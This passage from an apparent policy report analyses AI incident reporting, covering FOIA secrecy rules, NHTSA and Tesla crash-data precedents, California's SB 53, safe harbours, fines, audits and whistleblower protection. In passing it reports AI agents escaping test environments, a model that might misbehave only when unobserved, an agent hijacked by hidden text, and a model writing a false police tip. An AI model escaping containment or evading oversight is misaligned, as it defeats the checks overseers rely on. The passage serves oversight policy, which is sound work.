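The Court did not decide whether that promise is essential. The Department of Justice still advises agencies to consider it, and treats information as no longer confidential if the agency told companies beforehand that it would publish what they submitted. An agency that wants to release usage totals should therefore say so on the reporting form before the first company files.

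Two other rules leave some room for release. Since 2016, FOIA has allowed agencies to withhold a record only if they foresee harm from releasing it. Federal courts in Washington and New York look for harm to the company's business, which restores part of the old test, but a federal court in California has treated the loss of privacy as enough. Exemption 4 also protects only information that came from outside the government. In 1969 a court refused to apply it to the Veterans Administration's own tests of hearing aids, so an agency that tested a chatbot itself could probably publish the results.

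The Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority, with penalties of up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. FOIA's exemptions normally let an agency withhold a record without forbidding its release. Before 2019, however, the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4, which means an agency must withhold that information unless the law authorises its release. Courts have not settled whether that still holds now that the exemption is wider. An official who is unsure about a chart therefore has a personal reason to leave it out, unless a statute or regulation authorises its publication. A law on AI incidents could remove that worry by listing the fields the agency must publish.

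### Which vehicle data the public can see

Carmakers and consumer groups spent years arguing over the early warning reports that manufacturers send to NHTSA every quarter. NHTSA's *Confidential Business Information* (2007) sorted the reports into categories so that officials would not have to judge each company's confidentiality request separately.

| Early warning data | Treatment under the 2007 rule |
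|---|---|
| Claims about deaths and injuries | No general secrecy, except for the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number |
| Property damage claims | No general secrecy |
| Number of cars and other light vehicles built | No general secrecy |
| Production of other vehicles, such as buses and motorcycles | Confidential |
| Number of complaints, warranty claims and field reports | Confidential |
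| Copies of field reports | Confidential |

The rule keeps the identification numbers confidential to protect privacy, because they could be used to trace a vehicle's owner. The other confidential categories had to meet a competitive harm test that the Supreme Court later rejected, so NHTSA would probably find them easier to defend today.

The tyre industry wanted all the early warning data kept secret. Its trade association argued that the law did not require public access, that the reports contained proprietary data, and that publication would cause needless public concern and personal injury lawsuits, according to Automotive Fleet. Only the argument about proprietary data has much to do with trade secrets. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the law gave the data no blanket exemption from FOIA, according to FindLaw's *Pub. Citizen, Inc. v. Rubber Mfrs. Ass'n* (2008). Public Citizen,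 the consumer group that brought the case, welcomed the ruling in *Court Upholds Public Access to Crash Data* (2008) because it opened the data on deaths, injuries and property damage.

An outsider can therefore divide death and injury claims by the number of cars built, but cannot do the same for warranty claims, which may reveal a fault before anyone is hurt. In the General Motors case, the field reports on the ignition switch were in a category that NHTSA treated as confidential. The complaints that helped the Wisconsin trooper were public because drivers had sent them directly to NHTSA.

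### Tesla's blacked-out crash reports

For crashes involving automated driving, NHTSA followed the Justice Department's recommended approach. It told companies in its order that it "will not keep this information confidential", apart from a few fields, including the software version and the written account of the crash. NHTSA publishes the reports every month with personal details and claimed business secrets removed, and says it is still reviewing whether it can release more.

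Companies have used the exception very differently. Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles to black out every account of a crash, according to Electrek, while competitors such as Waymo and Zoox let the public read theirs. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 accounts for its robotaxis. Most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, so the redactions had also hidden evidence in Tesla's favour.

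The accounts also showed that a remote operator had been driving in at least two of the crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In July 2025, one such operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence in Austin. Anyone using the redacted reports to judge the software would have counted that crash against it, though the evidence suggested that the remote driving was at least partly to blame.

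Tesla continued to redact its reports on driver assistance. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* describes how its reporters match the redacted reports to local news of fatal accidents, one at a time. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA why it allowed the redactions, since its chief counsel can reject a claim of confidentiality (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Competitors' openness weakens Tesla's claim, because the Justice Department tells agencies to look at an industry's usual practice. But under the Supreme Court's test, how the owner treats the information also matters, and Tesla had kept its accounts of the crashes private.

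An AI incident form with the same exceptions would have the same weakness, because the public could not see the model version or the account of what happened.

### AI reports in California and the EU

California's SB 53 goes further than FOIA's Exemption 4. It exempts entire critical safety incident reports from the state's public-records law, even if they contain no trade secrets. Under FOIA, an agency must normally remove only the exempt parts and release the rest, which would usually include the date and the type of harm.

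The state's anonymised annual summaries must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers can redact their own published safety documents on the same grounds, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The law does not require a similar explanation for incident reports, so the public cannot learn how many the state has withheld on each ground.

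Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and information whose release would harm security or an investigation. It does not prevent them from warning the public. However, Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reports go to different bodies in the EU system, which are not required to combine or publish them.

Under a separate EU law on access to documents, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can refuse to release a document that would harm a company's commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Requesters can't make that public-interest argument under Exemption 4. In 2020 the EU's highest court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a drug company's clinical study report, because the company had not explained specifically how the release would cause harm.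 An AI company could also have to explain the harm specifically, but the reporting rules for AI are too new to have produced a comparable case.

### Reports that could help attackers

Some information is dangerous to publish, whether or not it has commercial value. A report on a hijacked agent might include the exact hidden text that took control of it. That text might not be a trade secret, since competitors might already know the trick, but criminals could copy it.

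On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret, but did not explain how to exploit them. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had told the government, had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. Readers had to trust the companies and the government about how serious the weaknesses were. An agency could describe a dangerous incident in the same way, although these were research findings, not incidents.

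*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving different readers different parts of the record. Governments would receive everything, including training methods and usage statistics. Vetted experts would receive information on risks, harms and safeguards, as would other developers that contributed reports of their own. An incident report would describe the hazardous use without revealing the model's architecture or training data. Developers could limit reports of the most dangerous capabilities to particular agencies.

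This would protect companies' secrets well, but, as with the Frontier Model Forum's exchanges, warnings would not go directly to the public or others an AI system might affect. Kolt and colleagues also propose removing companies' names from some reports, though they acknowledge that readers may be able to guess them.

Security concerns can justify delaying publication more easily than keeping information secret permanently. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, generally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An agency could set a similar deadline for publishing AI reports and extend it if the danger remained. It might have to keep some details about downloaded models secret for as long as people use them, because the developer cannot repair those copies. That would not justify withholding the date of the incident or the number of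 people harmed.

### Does compelled reporting violate free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to force people and companies to speak. Courts usually accept laws that require companies to state plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients, but they are much stricter when a law makes a company give its opinion on a controversial subject.

X Corp., the owner of the social network X, used this distinction to challenge California's AB 587. The 2022 law required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the state would post the reports online. In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that this part of the law was probably unconstitutional. The court reasoned that the reporting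 requirement made companies express views on contested political questions, and that California could have informed consumers in a less intrusive way. In a 2025 settlement the state agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

Keeping a disclosure confidential does not remove the First Amendment objection. In August 2024 the same court considered a California law that required online services to assess whether they might expose children to harmful content. The services would have given these assessments to the attorney general on request and not to the public, but the court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment. The ruling is relevant to the summaries of catastrophic risk that large AI developers must send to California every quarter, because they also contain a company's judgement about potential harm.

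Later rulings have been kinder to factual reporting:

- In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon law that makes drug companies report to the state on price increases. It also rejected a general challenge to a clause that lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it.
- In November 2025 the court temporarily blocked a California law on reporting climate-related financial risks but let one on reporting greenhouse gas emissions go ahead. It did not explain the difference, although an emissions figure is closer to a plain fact than an assessment of risk is.
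- In March 2026 a federal trial judge refused to block a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The AI company xAI had argued that the law took its trade secrets and compelled its speech, but it had not shown that its data sets were distinctive enough to be secrets.

No court appears to have ruled on incident reporting under SB 53. The cases suggest that a state faces little legal risk when it asks for a date, a model version, an injury or a number of users. The legal risk is greater when it makes a company say whether an event materially increased catastrophic risk, which is part of the definition of one type of critical safety incident. The state could reduce that legal risk by asking only for the facts on its form and leaving the assessment to officials. It could also specify, as US drug rules do, that filing a report is not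 an admission that the product caused the harm.

### What each form of release lets outsiders detect

An agency can choose among several forms of release, and each allows outsiders to discover different things.

| Form of release | What an outsider can detect | What the outsider is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | Causes that the company or agency overlooked; similar events at different companies | Events nobody reported |
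| Redacted reports | When and where events happened, and how many | The cause, if the account or version is missing |
| Delayed reports | Whether the company and agency responded properly | A danger while it can still be avoided |
| Aggregate figures | Large, lasting changes | A brief surge at one company |
| Reports for vetted readers | Causes and errors of classification, if the readers may publish them | Anything the readers did not look for |

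Aggregating reports can lose a lot of information. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten companies each normally file five reports a month. In April one of them releases a faulty update, files 20 reports, and withdraws the update, while the other nine file five each as usual. That company's count is 15 above normal, nearly seven times the usual variation from chance, which is the square root of the expected number. The combined total rises from 50 to 65, which is only about twice the usual variation.

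| Published figure | Expected | Actual | Usual variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| That company in April | 5 | 20 | 2.2 |
| That company over the year | 60 | 75 | 7.7 |
| All ten companies over the year | 600 | 615 | 24.5 |

The April figure exceeds the expected number by nearly seven times the usual variation, so an outsider would notice the surge at once. The company's yearly total exceeds its expected number by about twice the usual variation, enough to suggest a surge but not to confirm one. The surge is not visible in the industry's total. California's summaries will combine and anonymise reports in much the same way as the last row.

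An agency could release a report in parts. It could publish the date, product, version and type of harm within days, release the written account once the company had fixed the problem, and let vetted researchers read the rest. In lawsuits over federal records, agencies often have to list each document they withhold and the legal reason for withholding it. An AI agency could publish such a list every month, with the company's name beside each report. Even if every account stayed secret, readers would see if a company's reports rose from five to 20, and they could challenge the reasons for withholding the accounts.

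## Company incentives to report or stay silent

Secrecy rules matter only for records that an agency has received. When only a company knows about an incident, it must first decide whether to report it, and that decision depends partly on cost.

### The arithmetic of a report

A company that considered nothing but money would report an incident when:

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × added cost of being caught

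SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance that California will find out about an incident it has kept quiet. Its expected fine is:

10% × $1,000,000 = $100,000

Filling in the state's short form costs much less than the fine, so the fine would be enough to get companies to report if paperwork were the only cost. But a report can also lead to lawsuits. In the invented example below, the paperwork costs $50,000, and lawsuits would cost $20 million once outsiders knew about the incident.

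| Expected cost | Company reports | Company stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | $0.05 million | None |
| Lawsuits | $20 million | 10% × $20 million = $2 million |
| Fine | None | 10% × $1 million = $0.1 million |
| Total | $20.05 million | $2.1 million |

Staying silent is almost $18 million cheaper than reporting, and the fine would have to exceed $180 million to make reporting cheaper. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum fine of $10 million. That would have added only $0.9 million to the expected cost of silence.

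The example overstates the cost of reporting in California, where the reports are confidential and filing one would not make lawsuits certain. Losing permits or contracts can also make silence the worse choice. Cruise paid little in fines for its misleading crash report, but it then lost its driverless permits. If the company in the example would also lose a $500 million contract when a cover-up was discovered, its expected cost of silence would rise to $52.1 million, more than the cost of reporting. Managers may also obey the law because it is the law, or because they fear being prosecuted themselves.

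### What candour costs

A useful report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information to show what the company knew and when.

Reporting can also lead to an investigation, as it did when OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic's October 2026 disclosures drew criticism from the Philadelphia police and led the White House to demand immediate reports from the whole industry. A company that had found similar behaviour and said nothing would have avoided the criticism.

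A company that reports its incidents candidly may look less safe to customers than one that reports fewer. Suppose two companies each have 40 incidents a year. One searches its logs thoroughly and reports 30 incidents, while the other reports three. A hospital choosing between them on published counts would pick the second company, which is no safer and knows less about its own product. Each company might be willing to report if its rivals did too, but neither wants to go first. Requiring all companies to report removes much of this disadvantage, provided that the agency also checks how thoroughly each one searches for incidents.

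### The reason not to look

SB 53's reporting deadline applies when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, as the California Workplace Law Blog's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) notes. A company has no duty to report an incident it never detected. A company that pays for better monitoring therefore takes on further costs with each incident it finds.

New York's reporting deadline can start with a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which helps when a company ignores evidence but not when it never collects any.

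Companies have good reasons to monitor their systems anyway. An agent that misbehaves unnoticed can do more damage, and business customers expect security. The incentive is therefore more likely to weaken monitoring than to stop it. A company might, for example, search fewer old logs or employ fewer people to read flagged conversations.

Reporting duties could also affect how companies train their models. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 essay on the FRONTIER Act, argues that requiring a report for every escape from a test environment will push developers to build models that do not try to escape. But training can penalise only misbehaviour developers detect, so it might instead produce a model that tries to escape only when nobody is watching. An agency would receive fewer reports in both cases.

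A law could reduce the advantage companies gain from not looking for incidents by setting a minimum level of monitoring. For instance, it could specify how long companies must keep agent logs and what share of them they must review. An auditor could plant simulated incidents to test whether the monitoring catches them.

### Safe harbours and bars on use in court

A safe harbour makes reporting less risky. The best-known example is in aviation, where pilots who report their own mistakes to NASA can avoid fines and suspensions. Convergence Analysis (2024), an overview of AI incident reporting, credits the system with drastically reducing the US fatality rate. This probably overstates its effect, because regulators also required ground-proximity warning systems on large airliners in the mid-1970s. The system protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas an AI company would mainly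 want protection from lawsuits.

US federal law bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports, including its finding of probable cause, as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Investigators' factual reports remain admissible, so families of crash victims can still sue, using those facts and their own experts. Because the rule protects a public agency's conclusions rather than an airline's own admissions, it is only a partial model for AI companies' reports.

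Hospitals have more direct protection. Under a 2005 federal law, they can send reports of errors to certified patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot order them to hand those reports over. Patients' lawyers can still obtain the medical record. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation, and most of those said its feedback had helped them prevent later errors. Legal protection has limits, though, since four in ten hospitals had not joined, and the national database of these reports opened only in 2019, 14 years after the law passed.

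The main objection to safe harbours is that they can shield negligence. A company that knew about a fault for months could file a report shortly before a lawsuit and claim that its most damaging documents were protected. Victims need those documents because they rarely have other evidence of what happened inside the company. In 2017 the Florida Supreme Court rejected a similar attempt by a hospital to use the 2005 law to withhold incident reports that the state already required it to keep.

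### Protecting the report but not the facts

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Nathaniel Moran, tries to avoid this problem by separating a report from the events it describes. Developers of designated models would report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. These events include a model's attempts to evade oversight and some near misses that only luck kept from becoming serious.

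| Material | Treatment under the bill |
|---|---|
| The report itself | Nobody could use it as evidence against the developer, or demand it in a lawsuit |
| Documents created solely to prepare the report | The same protection |
| The incident and the company's conduct | Liability remains if someone proves it from information obtained independently |
| Information in the report | Governments could not use it to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting law or to prevent a risk to national security or public safety |

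If such a report were ever due in a case like Adam Raine's, his parents' lawyers could still obtain his messages and the company's automatic flags, because the company created those records in the ordinary course of business. They could not obtain an analysis written only for the Secretary, so they would have to work out the cause themselves, as they would if no report existed. Because of the word "solely," a company could not protect its engineers' existing emails by attaching them to the report.

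The design has a gap when victims do not know that an AI system was involved. The Philadelphia police apparently did not know that a model had written the false tip they received until Anthropic told them. The bill would exempt reports from public-records laws and does not require anyone to tell the people affected, so a victim could have the right to sue without suspecting that an AI system was involved. Requiring the company to give victims the date and a description of the event would solve this without releasing the report.

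The restriction on regulators is also broad. If reports showed that one company's safeguard kept failing, an official could order a repair only after showing that the order would prevent a risk to public safety. That should be easy for serious failures, but a company could dispute it for lesser ones. According to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the bill had one sponsor and went to a House committee in June.

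### The protection for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing data on cyber threats with the government or one another, provided they follow its rules, such as removing personal information unrelated to the threat.

This protection is now temporary, and the law behind it will expire again on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Companies deciding whether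 to share data cannot rely on a protection that may end within a week.

Legal protection has not been enough to keep companies and agencies sharing threat data. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the volume passing through the government's automated exchange fell by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, while the law was in force. This was partly because a federal agency had stopped contributing.

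The law would probably cover some facts about an AI agent's break-in, such as the addresses and methods it used. It would be much less likely to cover an explanation of why the agent left its test environment, and it does not cover harms such as delusions among chatbot users.

### Penalties and audits

Governments can also fine companies for failing to report harm. In January 2015 NHTSA fined Honda $70 million for leaving death, injury and warranty claims out of its early warning reports. That autumn Fiat Chrysler told the agency that it had under-reported too, and it later agreed to pay $70 million. The timing suggests that Honda's fine led Fiat Chrysler to check its own records, although NHTSA was already examining Fiat Chrysler's handling of recalls.

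Moran's bill would allow fines of up to $2 million and count each day of a continuing violation separately. If an unfiled report counts as a continuing violation, hiding an incident for a year could lead to $730 million in fines. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $73 million, more than the $20.05 million cost of reporting in the earlier example.

Daily fines can also discourage companies that have missed the deadline from reporting at all. After 30 days, a company that came forward could face a $60 million fine, so it might stay silent and hope nobody finds out. The bill tells the Secretary to consider good-faith efforts to comply, but a company could not know in advance how much that would reduce the fine. A published reduction for coming forward would give it a clearer reason to report.

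Audits make unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, but only if they happen often enough. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, found that workplace safety officials audited the injury records of about 250 of some 130,000 high-hazard worksites a year, or roughly one in 500. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so auditors could visit all of them every year.

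The FRONTIER Act would require yearly independent audits of large developers. The largest, about five companies, would also have to retain a licensed organisation for ongoing assessment. An auditor that depends on a company's fees has a reason not to upset it, and the bill would require GAO to report each year on whether the audit industry remains independent.

The table below uses the earlier example to show how these remedies work together. It assumes that a bar on using reports in court would cut the cost of lawsuits after a report from $20 million to $5 million, while lawsuits after a cover-up would still cost $20 million.

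| Remedy | Chance of discovery | Fine needed to make reporting cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | $180.5 million |
| Court bar | 10% | $30.5 million |
| Audits | 50% | $20.1 million |
| Court bar and audits | 50% | No fine needed |

With both remedies, reporting costs a company $5.05 million, while staying silent has an expected cost of $10 million before any fine. Kolt and colleagues recommend a similar combination of liability protection for companies that report, penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and auditors approved by regulators.

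### What employees add to the odds

Employees often know about an incident before any auditor does. Suppose that 20 people at a company know about an event, and that each has a 5% chance of telling the authorities. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will do so is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If fear of dismissal cuts each employee's chance of disclosing an incident to 1%, the chance that at least one of 20 employees discloses it falls to 18%. This calculation assumes that they decide independently, which colleagues do not, because they share the same managers and fears. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that one of the company's cars had dragged a pedestrian, but the company left this out of its crash report.

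Whistleblower laws try to reduce employees' fear of retaliation. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the protections in California's AI law build on the state's general whistleblower statute, which covers employees in every industry, and help enforce SB 53's transparency rules. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that employees can sue for damages and legal fees if their employer retaliates. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give directors quarterly summaries of the concerns raised. Once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

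The added protection covers only the relatively few employees whose jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and that legislators also removed contractors. The danger an employee discloses must generally meet the law's threshold for catastrophic risk, unless the employee is reporting a violation of SB 53 itself. An employee who warned the state that a chatbot was worsening users' delusions would probably have to rely on the general statute, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.

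Federal proposals would go further. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, favour the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to the public or to national security, even if no law has been broken. A version proposed as an amendment to the annual defence bill would also cover contractors. Under current law, a private-sector employee who had warned the government that OpenAI's test environment was insecure might have had no clear federal protection.

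The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, including employees, send incident reports to the Commerce Department, but it contains no protection against retaliation. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the omission odd because an earlier draft of the legislation had a strong whistleblower section.

Contracts can silence employees as effectively as firing them. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

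### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside group investigating the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

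The researchers gave their account in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each described a different situation:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. The letter says that company policies were still developing during the investigation and that he tried to follow them.
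- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable to human monitors. According to the letter, senior leaders knew of this work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- **Wang** said the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. The letter explains that she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.

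All three denied leaking information to the press. The public evidence cannot settle the dispute. The letter is more specific than OpenAI's statements, but it is the researchers' own defence, and it confirms that some of the underlying events took place. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot release without exposing the information it says the researchers mishandled.

SB 53 might not have helped the dismissed employees even if their account is entirely right. It protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside groups like METR. The letter also doesn't describe anyone being dismissed for reporting a specific catastrophic danger. Much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach came from the kind of contact with outside investigators that the law does not protect.

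The dismissals could discourage reporting whichever account is correct, because other employees do not know which conduct OpenAI considered a violation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats asked the company to protect whistleblowers. The researchers asked for written rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such rules would place little burden on OpenAI and make it easier to show that a future dismissal was justified.

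### Testing a safe harbour

GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for early, candid reports instead of adopting them permanently. A trial makes sense because the evidence from aviation and hospitals may not apply to AI companies.

Counting reports would be a poor way to judge the trial. If five companies together normally file 25 reports a year, chance alone typically moves the total by about five, so a rise to 30 could easily be chance. A rise to 50 would be harder to attribute to chance, but it could come from more incidents, more use or more willingness to report. Auditors could instead sample incidents from company logs and check what share the companies reported before and during the trial. The trial should also exclude companies that concealed an incident until someone else was about to expose it, so that they could not gain protection by reporting late.

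### Bonds that companies earn back

Kolt and colleagues propose that companies joining a voluntary reporting scheme pay a deposit, which the scheme would return in stages as long as they took part in good faith. The scheme could penalize companies that did not by keeping the rest of the deposit, without the need for a new law.

Suppose a company posts a $50 million bond and gets back $10 million a year. In the first year, a 10% chance of losing the whole bond adds $5 million to the expected cost of silence. By the fifth year only $10 million remains, so the same chance adds $1 million, and the incentive fades unless the company keeps topping up the bond. Someone independent would also have to decide what counts as bad faith, because the other members might be reluctant to punish a company for something they had done themselves.

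The companies least willing to report would simply not join. A government or large customer could change that by buying only from members.

### A national-security regime with 24-hour notice

The most demanding proposal comes from Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. It draws on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, and it works in three phases:

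1. **Before release.** The developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system does not pose an unacceptable threat. For example, it might claim that the model cannot help an amateur to find and exploit software flaws.
2. **After an incident.** An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that case. The developer must tell a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering it, and the agency can coordinate an emergency response.
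3. **Afterwards.** The agency can examine the model and the company's documents to find the cause, then require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

Tying incidents to the company's own claims would capture many near misses. If an amateur used the model to find a serious flaw and reported it responsibly, the developer would have to notify the agency even though nobody was hurt. The agency could also question the developer and order changes. SB 53's reporting section alone does not give those powers to the offices that receive its reports.

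The definition also gives developers a reason to promise less, because vague claims are harder to weaken. The agency would need to review each case before release and reject claims that no evidence could contradict. The 24-hour deadline still starts at discovery, so it would not make a company search harder for incidents. The agency's access to the model might, however, reveal what the company had missed.

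Ortega limits the proposal to extreme threats from publicly released systems. It would not cover Jacob Irwin's hospital stays, and it might have missed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test and involved an unreleased model. Ortega notes that developers could in principle also write security cases for internal use. After the summer of 2026, covering internal use looks more urgent than the original proposal, since most of the known escapes have happened before release.
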